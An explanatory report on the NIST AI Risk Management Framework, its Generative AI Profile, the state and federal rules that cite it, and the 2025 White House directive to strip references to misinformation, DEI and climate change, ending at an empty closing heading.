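# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the 2025 White House directive to revise it

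## What is the AI Risk Management Framework, and how does it work?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence, for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version, AI RMF 1.0, on 26 January 2023. It is about forty pages long and has two parts. In the first, NIST explains what it means by risk and by a trustworthy AI system. The second is a numbered list of outcomes for an organisation to work towards. In July 2025 the White House policy document "America's AI Action Plan" directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to a notice above the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a revised version is in progress.

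### NIST and the making of the framework

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and works mostly on measurement. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials to laboratories and provides official time services. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order a product off the market, and its guidance binds an organisation only where a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. Congress kept NIST in this non-regulatory role in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directed it to write the framework. According to NIST's roadmap for later work, the goal under the Act is a voluntary resource.

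NIST said on the day of release that the framework had taken 18 months to write, which puts the start in mid-2021. It began with a formal request for information, then published a concept paper for public comment. A first draft of the framework followed on 17 March 2022 and a second on 18 August 2022, according to NIST's news listing. Three workshops and many smaller meetings also informed the text. NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. Companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies all took part, according to the resource-centre page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

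### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as any engineered or machine-based system that, for given objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers spam filters as well as chatbots. The framework describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining them. The consequences can be good or bad, and the harm can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Firms ordinarily look mainly at risks to themselves, but the framework also counts harm to the people their systems affect.

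NIST concedes that much of this is hard to measure. Experts do not agree on robust methods, laboratory results may not hold in real use, and a company that buys a model may not know how the developer tested it. A system that replaces human judgement also needs a human baseline, which is hard to construct because people and machines do the same task differently. NIST adds that if an organisation cannot measure a risk, it should not infer that the risk is high or low.

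The framework sets out seven characteristics of trustworthiness that an organisation should look for in an AI system. They include being valid and reliable, which is the base for the rest. This means that objective evidence shows the system does its intended job, and that it keeps doing so without failure under stated conditions. The system should also be safe, so that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, and secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events. Finally, it should be accountable and transparent. NIST draws this characteristic as connected to all the others, since an outsider can hardly judge an opaque system on any of them.

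The fifth characteristic is "explainable and interpretable". Explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did and what the output means to the user. The sixth, "privacy-enhanced", covers people's control over information about themselves, including undisclosed facts that a model infers. The last is "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST separates three sources of bias: systemic (in institutions and society), computational and statistical (for instance, an unrepresentative sample), and human-cognitive (how people read a system's output). Any of the three can arise without prejudice. According to NIST, removing bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system with balanced predictions may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

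These characteristics can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect decisions about fairness. NIST advises making such conflicts explicit, resolving them according to the values at stake in the particular setting, and being able to justify the result. It treats validity and reliability as necessary but does not otherwise rank the characteristics, and it says that analysing a trade-off will not show how to resolve it. NIST's roadmap lists guidance on trade-offs among the work still to do.

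### The four functions

The second part of the document contains the Core, which has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, which are single numbered outcomes such as Govern 2.1. The tables in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) list 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject | Example, in brief |
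|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, roles and culture across the organisation | 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks |
| Map | 5 | 18 | The purpose and setting of one system, and whom it could affect | 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Testing and tracking of the risks | 2.11: evaluation of fairness and bias, with results on record |
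| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decisions, treatment of risks, monitoring | 1.1: a determination whether "development or deployment should proceed" |

The subcategories describe results and let organisations choose the method. Under Measure 2.10, for example, an organisation examines and documents the privacy risk of its system. NIST also states that the Core is not a checklist, nor necessarily an ordered set of steps, and organisations may choose which subcategories to use. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions apply to individual systems. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, then turn to Map and go on to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier steps as they learn more.

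### A lender's loan model, from start to finish

Suppose a lender wants to use a machine-learning model to approve or refuse personal loan applications. The subcategories in this example are NIST's.

Much of the work under Govern comes before anyone looks at the model. The lender's lawyers write down which lending, discrimination and privacy laws apply (Govern 1.1). The lender enters the model in an inventory of its AI systems (1.6), records who is responsible for what (2.1), and makes its executives answerable for the decision to deploy (2.3). If the model or the credit data come from a vendor, the lender needs a policy on risks from the vendor (6.1) and a contingency plan where a failure would be serious (6.2). It also plans how it would retire the model (1.7).

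Map concerns this one model. The lender documents what the model is for, who will use it and whom it will affect (Map 1.1), along with gaps in the model's knowledge (2.2). For example, its training data might include very few self-employed applicants. The lender then sets out the consequences of errors (3.2). The model can approve people who go on to default, or refuse people who would have repaid. The first error costs the lender money, while the second mostly harms the applicant and is easy to leave out of a business case. The lender also defines how a loan officer will oversee the model (3.5) and how much risk it is prepared to bear (1.5). It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

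If it does go ahead, the lender chooses metrics under Measure, starting with the most significant risks, and documents whatever it cannot measure (Measure 1.1). For example, it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its past data provide a lot of evidence about mistaken approvals but rather little about mistaken refusals. It should record that limitation under Measure 2.5, where it has to show that the model is valid and reliable. It also tests the model in conditions close to those of real use (2.3), checks that staff can explain the model and interpret its output (2.9), examines privacy (2.10) and compares results across groups of applicants (2.11). People who did not build the model take part in the assessment (1.3).

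Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, although the two groups have similar incomes and repayment histories. The lender achieves the outcome in Measure 2.11 once it has evaluated and documented that gap. The Core does not specify how large a gap is too large.

The Manage function covers how the lender responds to the gap. The lender can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk (Manage 1.3). It might retrain the model, send borderline refusals to a loan officer, or return to its old scoring rules, since Manage 2.1 includes considering alternatives that do not use AI. It might also launch the model as it is and document the remaining risk (1.4). After the launch, the lender monitors the model and gives applicants a way to appeal (4.1), makes someone responsible for switching the model off if it does not work as intended (2.4), and tells the people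 affected about errors (4.3).

Two lenders could get identical test results, one could launch its system while the other withdrew its own, and both could fairly say they had followed the framework. The framework allows this deliberately. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark, since it requires that the remaining safety risk not exceed the tolerance, but the lender sets that tolerance itself. NIST also writes that development and deployment should stop safely where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. The organisation again judges whether that is the case. Guidance on how to set a reasonable tolerance is also on NIST's list of future work.

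The advantage is that a hospital, a bank and a software firm can all use the same 72 outcomes. However, evidence that an organization followed them shows that it carried out a process, and is much weaker evidence of whether the resulting system is safe or fair.

Firm limits on risk, where they exist, come from outside the framework. NIST tells organisations to follow any legal or sector rules on risk first, and to define their own tolerance only where such rules are missing. A lender that is a national bank is also supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. OCC (2026) gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", including in credit decisions. The term here means AI in general. US agencies have been directed to use it since 29 September 2026, and it implies nothing about a system's ability. The AI Risk Management Framework keeps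 its old name on NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

### The Playbook and profiles

The Playbook, an online companion that NIST released on the same day as the framework, suggests practical actions for working towards the outcomes in the Core. It is also voluntary, and NIST intends users to choose from its suggestions. The Playbook is easier to change than the framework. NIST planned to accept comments on it at any time and review them twice a year.

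Profiles adapt the framework to a particular purpose. NIST describes several types but prescribes no template. A use-case profile applies the functions to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity used in many industries, such as large language models or cloud services. Temporal profiles come in pairs. The Current Profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now, the Target Profile describes how it would like to, and the differences between them show what it needs to fix. Our lender might find that it has an inventory of models but no procedure for switching one off, and budget for creating one.

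Anyone may write a profile. The roadmap lists lending as one of the sectors that could use one. The State Department produced a profile on AI and human rights, which NIST (2025) describes as a practical guide for governments, businesses and civil society. NIST has also continued to work on its own profiles. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, according to the overview page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

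### The Generative AI Profile

The longest worked-out profile from NIST deals with generative AI, that is, systems that produce text, images, audio or other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024 under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), to give the Generative AI Profile its formal title, begins with twelve risks that generative systems create or make worse:

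- easier access to information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, the confident production of false content, which many people call hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and homogenization, in which outputs become too uniform
- poor arrangements between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance on the system
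- damage to information integrity, including misinformation and disinformation
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- problems in the value chain, such as components that nobody has vetted

NIST limited the list to risks for which it found empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That evidence dates from mid-2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. For example, NIST cited research in which the language models of the time gave little more help with biological weapons than an ordinary search engine, and it recommended continued assessment.

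The rest of the profile is mostly a list of 212 suggested actions, which fall under 49 of the 72 subcategories. Each action has a code, such as GV-1.3-002 for the second action under Govern 1.3. The prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for Map, Measure and Manage. NIST lists the risks each action addresses, so a user can look up the risks relevant to a subcategory or the actions that address a particular risk.

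Suppose, for example, the lender adds a chatbot to tell applicants why it refused them. The chatbot could invent a reason or cite a policy that does not exist, a risk NIST calls confabulation. NIST links this risk to four of the trustworthiness characteristics (valid and reliable, safe, explainable and interpretable, and fair with harmful bias managed) and to 18 of the actions. Under GV-1.3-002, the lender would again choose its own minimum thresholds, this time for the chatbot's performance, and make them part of the approval for launch. Under MS-2.5-003, it would check the sources and citations in the chatbot's answers before and after launch. MG-4.1-002 covers monitoring after deployment for confabulation and other risks, and under MG-4.3-002 the lender would keep a record of errors and near misses.

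The tagging is not very systematic. None of the 18 actions tagged "confabulation" falls under Map, although one Map action (MP-2.3-003) recommends fact-checking the output of generative systems. NIST tags that action "information integrity", so a lender that searched only for "confabulation" would miss it.

The profile also has no actions for 23 subcategories. These include Map 1.5, on setting a risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed, which are arguably the two hardest decisions in the lender's case. The public working group that advised NIST had concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, which probably also explains why so many of the actions concern tracing where content came from. NIST said it might add the missing subcategories later.

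### Versions and review

NIST calls the framework a "living document." Major revisions change the first digit of its version number and minor revisions change the second, so the first minor revision would be AI RMF 1.1. NIST plans to list every change, with its date and a description, in a version control table. It has committed to reviewing the framework regularly and expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

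That date is an outer limit, so NIST could revise the framework sooner. NIST did not define what makes a revision major, so it can largely choose the next version's number. It has less discretion over the procedure. When work began, NIST set out attributes the framework should have, and it reprinted them in the final text. They include being consensus-driven and being updated through "an open, transparent process" in which all stakeholders can contribute.

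## Who uses the framework, and does it reduce harm?

NIST cannot require anyone to use the framework, so its legal force comes from governments that cite it. Federal agencies did so first, under President Biden, and a few state legislatures followed. None of them ordered companies to carry out all 72 subcategories. They mostly treat the framework as one way for an organisation to show that it took care, and they nearly always accept an alternative.

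### Federal agencies

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to coordinate AI use across federal agencies. OMB issued its rules the next year in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, a memorandum archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of minimum practices, including an impact assessment, to any AI that affects people's safety or rights, or else stop using it. An agency could ask for one extension of up to a year. Its chief AI officer could also waive a requirement in writing, for example if compliance would have increased the overall risk.

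An agency could have met every binding requirement without using the NIST framework. OMB "encouraged" agencies to draw on further good practice and listed the framework as one source, along with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (a White House statement of principles), international standards and a set of principles for employers. OMB did not specify which version of the framework to use.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14179 directed OMB to revise the memorandum, and OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). The new memorandum also sets minimum practices, now for "high-impact" AI, and gives agencies 365 days to document them. According to Epstein Becker Green's *New federal agency policies and protocols for artificial intelligence utilization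 and procurement*, these practices follow the NIST framework closely, although OMB left out specific references to it.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memoranda to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia. That advocacy led to the Blueprint, which the Biden memorandum drew on directly. This history suggests that the framework had not shaped federal practice so thoroughly that OMB no longer needed to cite it. The memoranda's resemblance to the framework may owe more to shared ideas than to NIST. Agencies' binding duties are in OMB's memorandum, so a revised framework would probably change little for them.

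### Colorado's safe harbour, and its repeal

Colorado gave the framework more weight than any federal memorandum did. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, including those on loans, jobs, housing and health care. A company using such a system had to run a programme to manage the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of "the guidance and standards set forth in the latest version" of the NIST framework, of ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI in an organisation) or of a comparable framework. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

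The act also contained a safe harbour, a defence for organisations that followed a named standard. To use it, a company had to discover and fix its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply otherwise with both "the latest version" of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that relied on NIST alone had a sound basis for its programme, but on a plain reading it did not have the defence unless it also followed another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The company bore the burden of proof, and the defence applied only in cases brought by the state's attorney general.

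The defence will probably never protect anyone. Lawmakers postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Akin Gump, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI then sued, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the act.

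The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not cite NIST or any other risk framework, and it has no safe harbour. Companies will have to tell people when automated technology influences an important decision, explain adverse outcomes, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, whichever framework it follows.

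The 2024 act is not repealed until January, so its duties appear to have taken legal effect on 30 June. However, Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). LawFuel reports that he intends to enforce neither act until he finishes writing the rules for the new one, which are due by 1 January.

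Reactions to the repeal depended on what people had wanted from the act. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center counts the risk management programmes among the important safety requirements that Colorado has lost. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, thinks the change simplifies compliance by removing vague standards.

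### Texas and Montana

Texas has the main safe harbour still in force. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature, 2025), effective 1 January 2026, bars companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can sue under the act, and companies first have 60 days to fix the violation.

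A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of several ways, such as through testing or feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

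Summaries of this clause tend to describe it as broader than it is. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's overview for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a defence for companies that comply with the AI Risk Management Framework, but the legislature named the profile rather than the whole framework. *Texas 89th Legislature*, from the law firm Jackson Walker, presents substantial compliance as a defence in its own right. The wording seems narrower, because compliance helps only a company whose own review found the problem. A company that learned of a violation from the attorney general's letter could follow every action in the profile and still be liable.

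The chatbot used by the lender from the previous section is generative, so the profile fits it well. For its loan model, which is not generative, the lender would probably have to argue that AI RMF 1.0 itself is "another" recognised framework, which seems a fairly safe argument. But the lender might not need a defence. The Texas act punishes intent, which unequal results alone do not prove, so the gap between approval rates of 60% and 45% would not be a violation by itself.

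Montana has a narrower provision for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The operator must write a risk management policy that "considers guidance and standards in the latest version" of the NIST framework, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The policy may instead consider an ISO standard or another recognised framework, and a plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is also acceptable. The operator may write the policy after deploying the system.

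Other states refer to standards in general terms. Fryc reports that California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to disclose whether and how they use "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and New York has a similar rule. Neither state requires developers to adopt the NIST framework. When Fryc wrote, a stronger bill was pending in Washington State, under which companies that followed the framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have been presumed to comply with the law.

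### What a revised text would change for a company

Colorado and Montana law refer to the latest version of the framework, and Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile. When NIST publishes a new version, the benchmark in state law therefore changes without a vote in the state legislature. This is convenient for technical revisions, but it also means a White House instruction to NIST can change that benchmark.

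| State law | What it cites | Role of the citation | Effect of a revised framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Framework, latest version | Benchmark for a mandatory programme, and part of a defence | Would have replaced version 1.0 automatically. Little practical effect, since the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2026 | No risk framework | None | None |
| Texas, 2025 | Generative AI Profile, most recent version | Condition of one defence | No direct effect unless NIST also revises the profile |
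| Montana, 2025 | Framework, latest version | One of several texts that a policy may consider | A new policy based on NIST would have to consider the new text |

If NIST published a new version of the framework, a Texas company relying on the 2024 profile would still be relying on the right document. But the profile uses the framework's numbering, so if NIST renumbered the subcategories, the company would have to match its records to the new codes.

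If NIST removed some of the profile's actions on bias, a lender that kept testing its chatbot for bias would almost certainly still "substantially comply", because doing more than the text suggests does not breach it. Another lender could drop those tests and still claim the Texas defence, but this would be risky because the defence covers only actions for penalties under that Texas provision. Federal discrimination law would still apply to its loans, and the lender would have less evidence of its own conduct. Deletions are therefore unlikely to put a careful company out of compliance, and would mainly lower the minimum for others.

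Additions would be harder on companies. The Texas clause has no transition period, and it does not specify whether the version that applies is the one in force at the time of the violation, the review or the lawsuit. A company can avoid this question by basing its programme on ISO/IEC 42001, which the White House does not control.

### Banks, courts and other countries

Both Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas act largely leave banks to their own supervisors. In Texas, a federally insured institution that complies with all banking laws automatically satisfies the ban on discrimination. For a national bank, the 2026 guide for federal examiners therefore matters more than a state safe harbour. The guide mainly covers generative AI and agents, which are systems that act on their own. The lender's chatbot would fall under it, but the loan model would fall under separate guidance on model risk.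 Examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not set a separate risk appetite for it. A bank must meet its supervisor's expectations rather than NIST's, though it may find some of its work on Map 1.5, which covers risk tolerance, useful for doing so.

Courts could also give the framework force without a statute. Fryc writes that they already use it to define reasonable care in negligence cases, but the decisions in the article's footnotes do not show this. The two on the standard of care, from South Carolina in 2000 and a federal court in Florida in 2012, are older than the framework. They support the narrower point that industry standards and advisory guidelines can be evidence of what a careful organisation would do. A lawyer could offer the NIST framework as evidence on that basis.

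Such evidence can also hurt the company that produces it. Fryc cites a 2008 Tennessee case against the carmaker DaimlerChrysler as one where following industry standards did not protect a company from punitive damages, because it knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it. A lender that records a gap in approvals under Manage 1.4 and launches anyway has followed the framework, but the record could be used as evidence that it knew about the gap.

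There is less evidence from abroad. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the framework in a catalogue of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes the framework as a non-binding guide meant to align with standards from other countries and organisations. The listing makes the framework easier to find, but it is not evidence that another government has based its rules on it.

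### How many organisations use it, and does it work?

Organisations do not have to register to use the framework, so there is no official list of users. Percentages for large American companies circulate online, but they cannot be traced to a survey and should be disregarded. Even in a well-run survey, it would be hard to define "use", because organisations choose their own subcategories. A bank that works through all 72 and a start-up that borrowed a few headings for its AI policy could both truthfully say they use the framework. A useful survey would have to ask which subcategories an organisation carries out, for which systems, and who checks.

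*AI Risk Mitigations*, a database from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists 2,206 measures against AI risks from 47 documents, including the Generative AI Profile. The team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions, then sorted the measures with the help of language models and checked the results against human reviewers. The database is good evidence of what people recommend, but the team cautions that it does not show which measures organisations use or how effective they are.

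A proper test would follow similar organisations over time, some with the framework and some without, and compare the harm their systems do. For lenders, that could mean counting wrongful loan refusals. Organisations that choose the framework probably have more staff and more cautious managers to begin with, so a simple comparison would make it look more effective than it is. Counts of reported incidents could make it look less effective. Organisations that follow Govern 4.3 have practices for identifying incidents, so they may report more of them than careless competitors, even if they cause fewer.

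Some of the necessary data should already exist inside companies, because organisations that follow Measure 4.3 document measurable improvements and declines in their systems' performance. But NIST does not ask them to publish these records under that measure, so outside researchers depend on companies' willingness to share them.

The framework may still prevent some harm. Without Map 3.2, which prompted it to write down the costs of errors, the lender in the example might never have thought about the creditworthy applicants it wrongly refused. Fryc calls frameworks of this kind "road-tested" guides to building trustworthy systems, but offers no measurements to support the claim. This evidence doesn't show how much harm the framework prevents, or whether a company would have taken the same steps without it.

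### Criticisms of the design

One weakness is that NIST does not certify users of the framework, so a hospital choosing between two vendors that both claim to follow it has to read their records to see what each means by that. The Texas attorney general would have to do much the same to judge whether a company "substantially complies". Defenders can reply that NIST is not a regulator and that organisations can seek outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's 2024 defence paired the framework with that standard, which suggests that lawmakers there saw the two as complementary.

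The lack of thresholds is a more serious objection. NIST's answer, in the framework text that AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reproduces in large part, is that people should use judgement in choosing both the metrics and "the precise threshold values". This is convincing for a document meant for every sector, but less so for the most severe harms, because it leaves the limit to the organisation that stands to gain from the launch. OMB's 2024 memorandum was firmer without setting numbers. It required every agency to take listed steps by a deadline, and to switch the system off if it missed the deadline without an extension or a waiver.

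The framework also offers little guidance on frontier models and agents. NIST wrote it in 2022, mostly for systems with a known purpose and a defined setting. Under Map 3.3, for instance, an organisation should specify the scope of a system's application. This is straightforward for a loan model but much harder for an agent that chooses its own steps and tools.

The framework's outcomes are general enough to cover agents. Map 3.5 deals with human oversight, Manage 2.4 with shutting a system down, and Measure 3.2 with risks for which no good metric exists yet. NIST can also add detail through new profiles. But an engineer who has to decide what an agent may do without approval will find few specifics in the Core. The 2026 guide for bank examiners is more useful on that point. It ties the strength of controls to what could happen if the agent fails, so a simple program authorized to make payments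 may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

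## What did the 2025 directive tell NIST to remove, and where is it in the text?

On page 4, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the Department of Commerce, through NIST, should revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The footnote to that sentence cites only AI RMF 1.0.

Of the three subjects, AI RMF 1.0 names only diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which has its own category. The word "misinformation" does not occur in the framework, but it does occur in the Generative AI Profile, which the footnote leaves out. "Climate" occurs in neither document. NIST therefore has to interpret the directive before carrying it out.

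### A recommendation to the Commerce Department

The sentence is the first of three recommended actions under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The other two are for the government to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, and for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

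A recommended action has little legal force by itself. The plan is not a statute or regulation, nor is it an executive order, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, which counts 90 actions in it. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025) uses the phrase "nonbinding policy goals". The plan applies mainly to the government and does not require any company to change anything, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The directive also has no deadline.

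Although the plan only recommends the revision, NIST can hardly ignore it. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan as the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, and the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST. NIST still has a lot of freedom in how to carry out the revision, because the White House did not list the passages to change or supply replacement text.

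### The administration's reasons

The White House does not give a separate reason for removing each subject. In the section on free speech, it says that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind, that government policy should not interfere with this, and that AI the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". The introduction to the plan adds that AI shapes how Americans consume information, so they must be able to trust it. In a White House (2025) press release, Sacks spoke of the need to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". The White House mentions climate in a different context, when it discusses the energy supply for data centres and promises to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma".

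The argument about speech is stronger than these phrases make it sound. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Texas has written the Generative AI Profile into law, and a company that wants the Texas defence may treat NIST's suggestions as expectations. One of them, MG-3.2-005, recommends filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Someone then has to decide what is false, and a cautious company could end up with a chatbot that refuses to discuss lawful opinions on a disputed subject. A supporter of the directive could make a similar argument about DEI, that Americans disagree about whether employers should aim for demographically mixed teams and a measurement agency gives one side technical authority.

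However, the free-speech argument applies much better to the profile than to AI RMF 1.0, which has no advice on filtering what people write or read. The argument also has no clear connection to climate change.

### From January to July 2025

Six months before the directive, on 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to develop AI free of ideological bias and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Andrews reports in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that the plan followed extensive public comment from academia, civil society and industry.

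The January order also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's Executive Order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. That review covered the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote under Biden's order, but not AI RMF 1.0, which NIST published nine months earlier under the 2020 Act. This may be why the directive cites only AI RMF 1.0, though the White House does not explain the choice.

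NIST had begun to move away from bias and misinformation as research topics four months before the plan. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had revised its agreement with the outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. The new agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST expected of them, and it asked them to give priority to reducing ideological bias. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracking where content came from.

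On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not tell NIST to revise anything, but it is probably the best guide to what the administration means by DEI in AI. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. It also counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, which is much broader than the workforce programmes the term usually refers to. National Law Review's *Winning the Race* (2025) describes the plan as part of the same general move away from DEI, and contrasts it with the emphasis on civil rights and equity in Biden's order.

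### What AI RMF 1.0 contains

A word search of both documents, leaving out figures and lists of references, gives these counts:

| Word | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| misinformation | 0 | 6 |
| disinformation | 0 | 8 |
| diversity | 7 | 3 |
| equity | 4 | 0 |
| inclusion | 2 | 1 |
| climate | 0 | 0 |
| environment or environmental, in the ecological sense | 12 | about 18 |

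The full phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" occurs only twice in NIST's framework. It appears in Govern 3, a category under which organisations prioritise workforce processes in these areas when they manage AI risks. It also appears in an appendix, which lists experts in these areas among the many people who might help design an AI system.

The subcategory Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risk, and gives demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity. Map 1.2 calls for the people who work out a system's purpose and setting to "reflect demographic diversity" and have broad expertise. NIST argues that people from different backgrounds share their assumptions more openly and so notice problems that a uniform team would miss, but the framework cites no study for that claim.

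"Equity" also appears in the section on fairness, where NIST says that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity". But Measure 2.11, the subcategory under which the lender compares approval rates, refers only to "fairness and bias" and contains none of the words the directive names.

A search for exact words misses some related passages. In the executive summary, NIST warns that AI systems without proper controls can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and lists social responsibility and sustainability among the core ideas of responsible AI. "Diverse" occurs nine times, in one case just to describe the many kinds of people who work on an AI system. NIST would have to judge each of these passages and uses by its meaning.

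Under one subcategory, Measure 2.12, an organisation assesses the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing its models. NIST also lists the environment among the things AI can harm, and mentions the environmental impact of computing in an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software. Its definition of safety, taken from an international standard, covers the environment too. Most of these passages aren't specifically about the climate, since the environment can also be harmed by, for example, a chemical spill caused by a faulty control system.

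### What the Generative AI Profile contains

NIST's profile discusses misinformation at length under the risk called information integrity, a term whose definition NIST adapted from a 2022 White House research roadmap. NIST uses "misinformation" for false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally, and "disinformation" for content meant to deceive or harm. One of its examples is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and briefly lowered the stock market.

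The definition covers more than politics. NIST notes that misinformation can result from confabulation, so the lender's chatbot produces misinformation if it invents a reason for refusing a loan.

Only three of the 212 suggested actions contain the word "misinformation", but NIST tags 73 with "information integrity". Many of those 73 are about tracing the origin of content, for example with watermarks or records of changes. The tag is again a poor guide, since MG-2.2-005 recommends checking output for potential misinformation but isn't tagged "information integrity".

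Another 57 actions are tagged for harmful bias and homogenization. NIST's examples include image generators that show too few women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. The "woke AI" order is about the opposite error, such as adding women to pictures of medieval popes. A developer could make this second error while correcting the first.

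In a footnote, NIST concedes that people can disagree about when a difference between groups is harmful, and says it highlights cases in which AI leaves someone worse off than no AI at all. The same tag also covers technical problems that have little to do with DEI, such as model collapse, in which a model trained on too much synthetic data loses parts of the original data's range from its output.

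Environmental impact has the fewest suggested actions of the three risks, with four. NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York, but notes that there is no agreed method for estimating such impacts. The suggested actions include measuring energy and water use and verifying that carbon offset programmes work. These passages are the closest to the topic of climate change in either document.

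Altogether, 118 of the 212 actions have at least one of the three tags. For 45 of them, NIST lists no other risk.

### Three ways to carry out the directive

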